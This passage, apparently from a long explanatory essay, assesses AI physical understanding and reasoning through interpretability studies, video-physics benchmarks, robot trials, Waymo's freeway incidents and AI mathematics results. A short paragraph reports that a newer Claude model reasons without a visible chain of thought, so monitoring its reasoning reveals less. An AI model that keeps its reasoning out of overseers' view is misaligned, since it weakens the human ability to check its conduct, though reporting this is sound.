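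Small networks are most useful for testing claims about what prediction can or can't do in principle. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. It doesn't show that a commercial chatbot models a kitchen equally well, because Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the training games covered it very thoroughly, whereas ordinary text includes only a few of the facts about any physical scene.

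Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the board layout, so the result doesn't depend on one design. But Yuan and Søgaard trained these models on Othello too, so the result is weak evidence of what a model learns when games make up a tiny part of its training data.

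The failures are at least as hard to generalise. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks and can write a program that simulates gravity. Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that those ten values were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. Only the planet's distance from its star changes within a system, so anyone who recognised the pattern could have calculated every missing value from a single known one. These models could surely have stated Newton's law of gravity if asked, so their difficulty seems to have been recognising when it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and its results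 may not hold for the models of December 2026.

Circuit tracing gives more direct evidence about commercial models, though the model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was small and is now two years old. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model, which suggests that scale makes representations more general.

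The researchers who developed these methods have become less ambitious about explaining neural networks completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand the networks' mechanisms fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them for monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

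The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading such a model's chain of thought reveals less about how it reached an answer.

Some researchers are less pessimistic about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He says most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, although he calls his essay a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually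 less well than programs trained to detect it.

If Cammarata is right, tracing a computation should become much easier, because researchers could study the network itself instead of an imperfect substitute. They would still have to show how the neurons work together. The most convincing test of physical understanding would repeat the Othello study with a frontier model and an everyday scene. Researchers would find where the model represents a cup on a table, edit that representation to put the cup on the floor, and check whether the model stops predicting that the cup will fall.

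## Controlled tests of physical understanding

Researchers can also test physical understanding without access to a network's weights. Psychologists developed one such test for babies, who can't say what they expect but tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In one version, a ball rolls behind a screen, which then lifts to show nothing there. If babies stare at the empty space for longer than they would at a ball, they probably expected the ball to still exist. This method, called violation of expectation, works on anything whose surprise a researcher can measure.

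### Possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for AI systems. The team at Meta used a video-game engine to make 1,416 realistic clips of about ten seconds each. The clips test understanding of four principles that people grasp early in life: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

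The clips come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and if there is no brick, it should roll straight on. Swapping the endings gives the two impossible clips, in which the ball passes through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. A system that had learned to label every clip with a brick as impossible, or every clip in which the ball changes course, would be wrong about half the clips.

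The researchers ask models that accept questions whether a clip is plausible. For models that only predict video, they measure surprise, which is the gap between the model's prediction and what the clip then shows. Surprise should be higher for the impossible clip than for its possible twin. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are Meta systems based on LeCun's JEPA design.

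| | Original IntPhys (simple scenes) | IntPhys 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the original test but close to chance on the new one, which has realistic scenes, objects that disappear for longer, and moving cameras. Its first score was therefore much weaker evidence of physical understanding than it seemed. The comparison with people also favors the models, because it uses each model's best result from about a dozen runs.

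Part of the gap may come from limited memory. The predictive models typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time, so if a ball stays behind a wall long enough, the frames that showed it are no longer in the model's input. Losing track of the ball is a weakness in a system meant to track objects, but it is a different failure from predicting that solid objects will pass through each other.

### Questions about matched videos

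Models can also take shortcuts on questions about videos. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a model can answer many of these questions from the wording alone or from a single frame. For example, no one needs to watch a video to say that a wine glass breaks when it hits a stone floor. Researchers can detect such shortcuts by withholding the video or shuffling its frames, and can block many of them by using pairs of nearly identical videos that have different answers.

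The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark uses such pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. A model that guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time, and one that relies on the wording always fails because it gives the same answer twice. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%. Models also scored lower than people on CausalVQA, which uses real footage and includes questions about what will happen next and what would have happened under different conditions.

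Those results are from 2025. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on real and AI-generated videos. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for two pairs of models on five of the paper's reasoning tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
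| Identify the physical mechanism | 56.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Say what would make an impossible event possible | 71.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Predict what happens next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Predict the result of a changed condition | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| All five tasks | 49.9 | 68.5 | 57.6 | 73.1 |

The last row is recalculated from the individual scores. The published averages are lower for the two newer models (62.7% and 67.9%), apparently because they include a sixth task that the averages for the older models leave out. The improvement is therefore larger than in the published figures.

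However, about half of the improvement comes from putting frames in order. The task closest to the definition of physical understanding used here is predicting what happens next. Out of 135 questions on this task, GPT-6 Sol got two fewer right than GPT-5.2, while Opus 5.5 got 14 more right than its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol was also worse than GPT-5.2 at recognising when a video doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, such as one about the exact friction between a hoop and someone's clothes.

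The low prediction scores are hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues don't report how accurately people answer these questions, some of which depend on fine distinctions, such as whether an object stops before a line or exactly on it. The correct answer is whatever happens in the part of the video the model doesn't see. When the video is AI-generated, that ending may break the laws of physics, so a model could lose marks for a sound prediction.

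Scores have risen more clearly on questions closer to a school physics lesson. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple setups involving balance, levers and inertia. GPT-4 Turbo scored 47.5% on balance, 42.9% on levers and 60% on inertia, while GPT-5 scored 70%, 76.2% and 77.5%.

### Videos that look right

A video generator has a harder task than a model that picks an answer, because it has to show everything that happens. Physics-IQ, an early test, compared generated videos with film of real events in 66 physical scenarios. Mak and colleagues summarise the result as showing that visual realism did not imply physical understanding. Later, *YoCausal* (2026) also found little relationship between a generator's grasp of cause and effect and how attractive its videos were, with a rank correlation of 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

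In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had video generators continue scenes in which an object falls, then calculated its acceleration from its tracked position. On real footage, the method gave 9.78 m/s², almost exactly the true value of 9.81. The generated objects usually followed realistic paths but fell at the wrong rate. In simulated scenes of objects dropping straight down, the average acceleration was 5.8 m/s² for Kling 3.0 and 1.2 m/s² for Runway Gen-4.5.

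An object that starts from rest falls a distance of ½ × acceleration × time², so a one-metre drop on Earth should take 0.45 seconds. At Kling's average acceleration it takes 0.59 seconds, and at Runway's it takes 1.28 seconds, which is slower than on the Moon.

Kling and Runway received only a still image, which doesn't show how fast anything was already moving. Their training data may also have included slow-motion film. Footage played at half speed shows a quarter of the true acceleration, and footage played at just over a third of normal speed would produce Runway's average. But slow motion can't explain why the acceleration varied so much between attempts, even for the same object on the same path.

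Results also varied widely for NVIDIA's Cosmos generators, which received a short clip instead of a still image. Cosmos-2.5 averaged 10.5 m/s² in simulated drops, which is close to the right answer, but it averaged 4.8 m/s² when continuing real footage, so the good average was probably luck. The generators' videos also showed little difference between a steel ball sinking through thick liquid and one sinking through thin liquid, although most showed a difference between a very slippery ramp and a very rough one.

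### Scores for each physical law

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgement instead. They gave eight generators 250 prompts, each with a starting image and a description of what should happen. After removing careless raters, they had scores from 352 people for how well the videos followed 13 physical laws, from 1 (completely implausible) to 5 (completely plausible). No generator scored above 3.3 overall. The table shows the two best, with some of the rarer laws combined.

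| Law | Wan2.2 (27B) | Veo 3.1 | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 3.15 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| Collision | 3.13 | 2.99 | 2.68 |
| Gravity | 3.23 | 3.21 | 2.81 |
| Material properties | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.84 |
| Inertia | 3.23 | 3.32 | 2.85 |
| Solid objects don't overlap | 3.49 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
| Buoyancy, and liquid meeting solids | 3.15 | 3.70 | 2.99 |
| Flow of liquids | 3.17 | 3.82 | 3.11 |
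| Liquids keep their volume | 3.21 | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| Shadows and reflections | 3.55 | 3.69 | 3.24 |

Video generators have the most trouble with contact between solid objects. A falling ball follows a smooth curve that a model can extend from one frame to the next. When the ball hits something, its direction changes within a frame or two, and the new direction depends on the angle, the speed and what both objects are made of.

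In one failed case, the prompt for the video generator LTX-2 described a player kicking a ball that bounces off a wooden fence and changes direction. The generated clip contained neither a kick nor a bounce, and people gave it the lowest score on every measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers were testing as an automatic judge, gave it 5 out of 5 for momentum and praised the missing bounce as realistic.

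Human ratings can also be unreliable. In another video, a steel ball rolls into a second one and both stop, as the prompt specified. People rated the collision 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini rated it 1, partly because it violated conservation of momentum. Lin and colleagues treat this as Gemini's mistake, but a steel ball that hits an identical one at rest should send it rolling away, so Gemini was right about the momentum if the clip matched the prompt. The human ratings measure how plausible a video looks to people who have just read what is supposed to happen.

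### Chains of events

Many useful predictions involve several events in a row, such as a ball knocking over a domino, which topples others until the last one hits a bell. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, simulated 50 such scenes and gave the first frame of each to nine publicly available video generators. The score is the area where both the generated and simulated videos show movement, divided by the area where either does.

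The generators averaged 0.194 for movement in the right place at any time. If the two areas were the same size, about a third of each would overlap with the other. The generators averaged only 0.043 for movement in the right place at the right time, or 0.063 after allowing for videos that ran too fast or too slow.

The researchers also tried describing the whole chain of events in the prompt, so that the generator didn't have to predict what would happen. The videos then satisfied 33% of the questions about the events, up from 19%, but their score for place and time rose only to 0.067. The description helped the generators show the right events much more than it helped them show those events correctly. In a domino scene, for example, the best generator repeated an earlier part of the motion.

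When Li and colleagues looked for the first error in 90 of the videos, 84% had failed at something basic: objects changed or vanished, or an expected event didn't happen. Little of the failure therefore comes from comparing each video with one exact simulation, which is a harsh test because a tiny difference in how the first domino falls can change everything after it. The generators also responded poorly when the researchers removed, moved or resized an object or changed its mass. Sometimes the video hardly changed, and sometimes it changed in places that the altered object could not have affected.

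### Predicting a description instead of pixels

LeCun would expect much of this. A model that predicts pixels has to account for details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of every leaf on a tree. His JEPA design (short for joint embedding predictive architecture) predicts an abstract description instead. To train V-JEPA, the video version, a program repeats these steps:

1. It hides part of a video.
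2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part.
4. A predictor estimates the second representation from the first, and training reduces the error:

error = distance between predictor(representation of visible part) and representation of hidden part

The encoder can omit the leaves, since including them would only increase the error. But it could also omit everything and give every video the same representation, in which case the predictor would always be right and the model would be useless. V-JEPA avoids this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, instead of training it directly to reduce the error.

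*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares JEPA models with VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and LTX-Video, a generator that learns to turn noise into video. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a probe, like those used on the Othello networks, to use the network's activations to tell plausible videos from implausible ones. They adapted the minimal pairs to this yes-or-no task. For IntPhys 2, they required the probe to rank both possible clips in a set above both impossible ones.

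| Network | Minimal pairs, both right (%) | IntPhys 2, whole set right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 95.0 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 94.4 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.5 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | 83.0 | 48.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 17 |

The JEPA models did best on the minimal pairs, but a model that predicts pixels did best on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA's successors did no better than it on the minimal pairs. The networks differed in size and training data, and V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2 varied by about 12 points between runs. These results therefore don't show that predicting pixels prevents a network from learning physics, or that predicting representations is enough to learn it.

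These scores are much higher than those based on V-JEPA 2's own surprise, even though ranking a whole set correctly is a stricter test. The probe learned from labelled examples, so it could find information that the network itself may not use in its predictions.

Robot planning tests whether a model's predictions are useful. Meta gave V-JEPA 2 additional training on about 62 hours of robot video to predict how an arm's movement would change the representation of a scene. To pick up an object, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, chooses the one that ends closest to the representation of a goal image, makes the first movement and plans again. Meta reported that robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The system is a world model in the engineers' sense, and it works without generating video. However,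 the tasks were short, and someone had to supply a picture of the goal.

All these JEPA models come from Meta. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes a model from LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, so they offer no independent evidence that the company has solved the problems Meta's models had.

### The case for generating whole scenes

Supporters of generators can point out that a JEPA model's predictions are lists of numbers, which people can't watch, while anyone watching a generated video can see if a ball goes through a wall. The video can also be used to train another system. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, developers hope to replace hand-built physics simulators, which can be slow and limited in variety, and to produce rare situations on demand. Google's Genie goes further by generating environments that a user or an AI agent can act in. Generators also don't require deciding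 in advance which details matter, which is useful because a crack in a cup might look like noise until someone fills the cup with tea.

This case depends on the physics being accurate enough. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that a simulator with the wrong gravity can't produce training data for a machine that has to work in the real world. A few seconds of inaccurate video may still help teach a robot to recognise objects, but not to catch them.

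Video generators are improving. *Physis-Lang* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, reports that on a revised version of Physics-IQ, the older CogVideoX1.5 scored 22.5, Google's Veo 3.1 scored 35.0 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano scored 40.2. Cosmos3-Nano's score rose to 43.4 when it was trained on 183,000 real videos with captions explaining the causes, physical laws and effects involved, and a language model added the same kinds of explanation to each prompt.

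Lu and colleagues conclude that language alone can make generated videos more physically plausible. That would be evidence against the view that text contains little useful physical knowledge. But they also chose many of the videos to cover the generators' weaknesses, so we can't credit the captions with the whole three-point gain.

### What a bad video can show

A video generator can produce a bad video for reasons other than a poor understanding of physics. It may misread the prompt, lose track of an object or get the playback speed wrong. Similarly, most people know how a glass falls and shatters, but few could draw it frame by frame.

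Two of these studies tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video. A probe judged both videos correctly from the model's activations in 83% of the minimal pairs. When the model had to generate chains of events, it scored 0.037 for movement in the right place at the right time, slightly below the average. The network contained some information about what is physically plausible but didn't turn it into correct motion.

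So a video that gets the physics wrong is weak evidence that a model has no physical knowledge, but much better evidence that it can't yet serve as a simulator. It is also poor evidence about language models, which could answer a question about a falling cup by writing a program that calculates where it lands. However, the orbit experiments showed that a model may be able to state a law but fail to recognise when it applies. Controlling a robot hand also requires reliable predictions about contact between objects, where the video generators did worst.

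## Performance of robots and driverless cars

Physical work is a harder test than questions about videos, because a robot that misjudges how a cup will slide drops it. Yann LeCun often challenges the AI industry by saying that no robot is as capable as a house cat, or can clear a dinner table the first time it is asked, as a ten-year-old can. He also says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have spent years teaching cars to drive themselves. He doesn't expect language models to close the gap, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

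The challenge combines two separate complaints, about how skilled machines become and how fast they learn. A car might need a billion miles of practice to become safer than any human driver, and a robot might learn a chore from two examples but still do it badly. The house cat is a less useful standard, because cats can't clear tables either and nobody has said which tests a robot would have to pass to match one.

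Counting hours of practice is also slightly biased against the machines, because the teenager has already spent 16 years watching things move. LeCun would agree, since he thinks those years gave the teenager a world model. A fairer comparison would use a robot that has also had general training and count only the extra practice it needs for a new task.

### Brackets, light bulbs and bin bags

Google DeepMind's robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motor commands. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announces the newest version and calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers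 in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

The robot worked in a real factory, but the job was narrow, and Google hasn't said how many attempts it made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics* that a robot folding laundry can miss a corner and try again, whereas a dropped bracket can hold up a whole line. Factories want thousands of cycles in a row without an error that a person has to fix. If failures are independent, a robot with a 96% success rate has a 36% chance of completing 25 cycles without a failure. For a 50% chance of completing 1,000, it would need a success rate of about 99.93%, or nearly 60 times fewer failures. The required rate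 would be lower if the robot could pick up a bracket it dropped.

In the laboratory, Google tested the same model on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline. These gains are presumably relative, so the robot's usefulness depends on the baseline rate. Doubling could raise success from 40% to a useful 80%, or from 10% to only 20%, which is too low to be useful.

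Google published more detailed figures for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. The table shows some of them, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Robot | Success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick something up from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3 |
| Pick something up from a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4 |
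| Pick something up from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7 |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 92 |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 44 |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 40 |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 36 |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 32 |
| Pick up and place objects | Franka Duo, simple grippers | 74.2 |

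The two light bulb tasks are the most informative pair because they use the same hand and nearly the same turning movement, but only screwing a bulb in requires the robot to line it up with the socket first, and a crooked bulb jams. The difficulty is probably controlling contact between solid objects, which is also where video generators do worst.

These rates are too low for most chores, which consist of several steps. With a 74.2% chance of success at each step, a robot would complete five steps in a row only 22% of the time. If it could notice each failure and try once more, that would rise to 71%. Gemini Robotics 2 includes a planning model that tracks progress and corrects failed steps, and Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it can manage tasks lasting several minutes. But retrying works less well for a robot than for a program that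 writes code, because a robot can't always undo its mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

The planning model is better at following events than the robot's hands are at carrying out actions. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model was 91.3% accurate at finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, but its average error was 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size would mean pouring almost 50 millilitres too much or too little.

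### Language models at the controls

Chatbots can now operate robots, but their scores can mislead. If a language model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts to do chores with a simulated humanoid, its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, because the attempts are so few. A simulation also leaves out worn joints and dirty cameras, and its physics may be wrong.

How well such a score reflects a language model's physical skill depends on how much of the control the model handles itself. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. None of the leading models it tested could control a humanoid without such a controller, although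 newer models had made real gains.

When a language model directs a robot through a separate controller, the controller handles the physical movement. Deciding what to do next still takes some physical understanding, and a person who decides to pick up a cup doesn't plan the contraction of each muscle either. A success by the combined system is good evidence that the language model can choose sensible actions and notice their results, but little evidence about whether it could learn to balance.

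Speed is another obstacle. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models think slowly between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but suggests that both problems can probably be overcome. A pause of a few seconds is acceptable when a robot is choosing which shelf to tidy, but far too long when it has started to fall.

### New objects, new homes and new bodies

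Developers usually teach a robot by teleoperation, in which a person controls it remotely while a computer records the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says that someone performs the task this way hundreds of times before a model learns it. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Google trained Gemini Robotics 2 on teleoperation, videos and simulations, and that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. That need for specific training supports LeCun's point about the dinner table.

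Robots can handle some new situations. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes Google's team asking a two-armed robot to do unfamiliar tasks with objects it hadn't seen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a related model could follow the pattern of a handful of human demonstrations. Neither account gives a success rate for such tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2 succeeded in most of its attempts to move new objects in unfamiliar laboratories, though these were on laboratory benches, which are less cluttered than most kitchens.

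In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model by having mobile robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, along with much more data of other kinds. As the company added homes to the training set, performance in new homes improved until it was close to that of a model trained in the test homes. A robot trained on a chore can therefore do it in an unfamiliar house, but this does not mean it can do a new chore.

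Parada says that a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If each example takes a minute, 200 take a little over three hours, much less than the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice. On this measure, the gap in learning speed is smaller than LeCun's comparison suggests.

But after those hours, the teenager can drive on roads she has never seen, while the robot has learned to do certain tabletop tasks with new arms. She also learns from her own errors, whereas most of the robot's examples show a person doing the task correctly. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

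### Waymo's average and its exceptions

Driverless cars are the best evidence against the complaint that AI systems lack skill in the physical world. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has published analyses of more than 100 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, and reports that they had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This record is not evidence that AI systems learn to drive quickly, since Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and its cars also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps.

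On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a section of U.S. Route 101, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as ABC News reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere but kept operating on city streets. The company said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

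The two sets of facts are compatible because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over all situations of (share of trips with that situation × failure rate in it)

Suppose one trip in 10,000 encounters an unusual road closure, and the car mishandles half of these closures. This would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but at half a million trips a week, cars would drive somewhere they shouldn't 25 times a week, perhaps towards people working on the road.

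Waymo's average also describes city streets better than freeways. The company operates in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The record is also short for judging deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show reliably whether the cars also prevent deaths.

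Rare situations are informative because the car can't rely on having met many like them. A driver who knows what cones are for can make sense of an odd arrangement, but a car that has learned typical arrangements may not. The history of the incidents is consistent with Waymo's cars having learned typical arrangements rather than what cones are for. The cars had done something similar on 18 May, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the pattern continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that the company had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June.

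The three cars that entered the same closure also show a risk that is smaller with human drivers. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once. However, a successful correction also reaches all of them, while each new teenage driver has to learn from the beginning.

These incidents are weaker evidence about how well the cars understand physics, because nothing in the accounts suggests that they failed to predict how an object would move. They seem to have missed what people meant by closing a lane or driving slowly across the road, which is a more social kind of common sense. The cars may also have understood the scene poorly because of faulty sensors or maps. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often they do.

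### What holds the robots back

Hardware explains less of the gap than one might think. If a person can make a robot do a task by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for that task, at least at the operator's speed. In *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*, Lellouche (2026) concludes that humanoids still can't do many things without a human operator, which suggests that the software is limiting them. Missing senses have also mattered less than expected. After more demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. The designer interviewed by Scientific American had thought both tasks would require a robot to sense force.

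That example also shows how hard it is to separate a lack of data from a lack of understanding. A robot that becomes good at inserting one key after another thousand demonstrations was short of data, but if it also becomes good at inserting keys, plugs and light bulbs it has never handled, it has learned something general about fitting objects together. Today's robots seem to be in between, since they transfer skills to new objects, rooms and robot bodies but often need fresh examples for a new kind of task. A poor world model, which is LeCun's explanation, would account for that, but so would the small amount of robot data. The web supplies a great deal of text, and there is no comparable source of data on the forces in a hand.

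Safety requirements explain another part of the gap, but only in how widely people use the machines. California took Waymo's cars off freeways after incidents without injuries, so their absence doesn't mean they usually can't drive on freeways. A robot that works near people also has to move slowly and stop when someone comes too close. Such rules can't explain why a robot fails to screw in a light bulb in a laboratory.

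A simple experiment would help separate the remaining failures of control from the limits of the robot's hands and cameras. Human operators could control the robot through the tasks in Google's table, seeing only through its cameras and using the same hands and time limit. If they screwed in the bulb 95% of the time, poor control would almost entirely explain the model's 36% success rate. If they managed only 50%, the hands or cameras would be a large part of the problem. The experiment would take developers little extra work, because their operators already perform many such tasks to produce training data.

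## Performance on research problems and professional work

AI systems have advanced further in mathematics, which requires no physical perception or movement, than in kitchen work or freeway driving. Their results on open problems bear directly on whether they reason, because a model can't copy an answer that nobody has found. These results rule out recall, the simplest alternative to reasoning, but they don't show how the model found the answer. It may have worked much as a mathematician does, or it may have made a huge number of attempts until one passed a check.

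### From a school competition to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. The problems were new, but the people who set them already had solutions, and Olympiad problems can often be solved with techniques that worked on earlier ones.

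Open problems are different, because nobody knows beforehand whether known techniques are enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a lesser result on the same subject as an "unintended byproduct". The paper, published under the name Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and its verification, and a person with posing the problem and guiding the work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

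The next three months brought several larger results. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed a computer-checked version. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days or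 less to prove a less famous conjecture, a 2008 one about quantum computing.

### How a model disproved Erdős's conjecture

The unit distance result is the easiest to examine, because mathematicians have rewritten the proof in a form that people can follow. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and each point inside it has four neighbours at the right distance. A large grid with a spacing of one fifth does better. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away, so each point well inside the grid has 12 such neighbours. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős reached

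number of pairs = n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts probably agreed. OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Roughly, the proof works like this.

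1. Treat each point as a complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, as (3 + 4i) ÷ 5 does.
2. Erdős's grid uses whole numbers for a and b. Replace them with a richer number system, in which many more numbers have length 1.
3. Take a sequence of ever larger systems of this kind. The supply of numbers of length 1 grows fast enough to outweigh the costs of using a larger system, provided that one chooses the systems well. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that suitable ones exist.
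4. Cut a bounded piece out of each system and map it onto the plane, which gives the points.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) identify letting the number systems grow without limit as a new ingredient in the disproof. But other researchers had already used such sequences of systems to build codes and pack spheres, and the idea of looking for counterexamples there was "not altogether new". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI likewise said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new.

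The division of labour was unusually clear:

| Contribution | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem, as one of a collection of Erdős problems | OpenAI staff |
| Finding the counterexample and proving that it works | The model, in one attempt |
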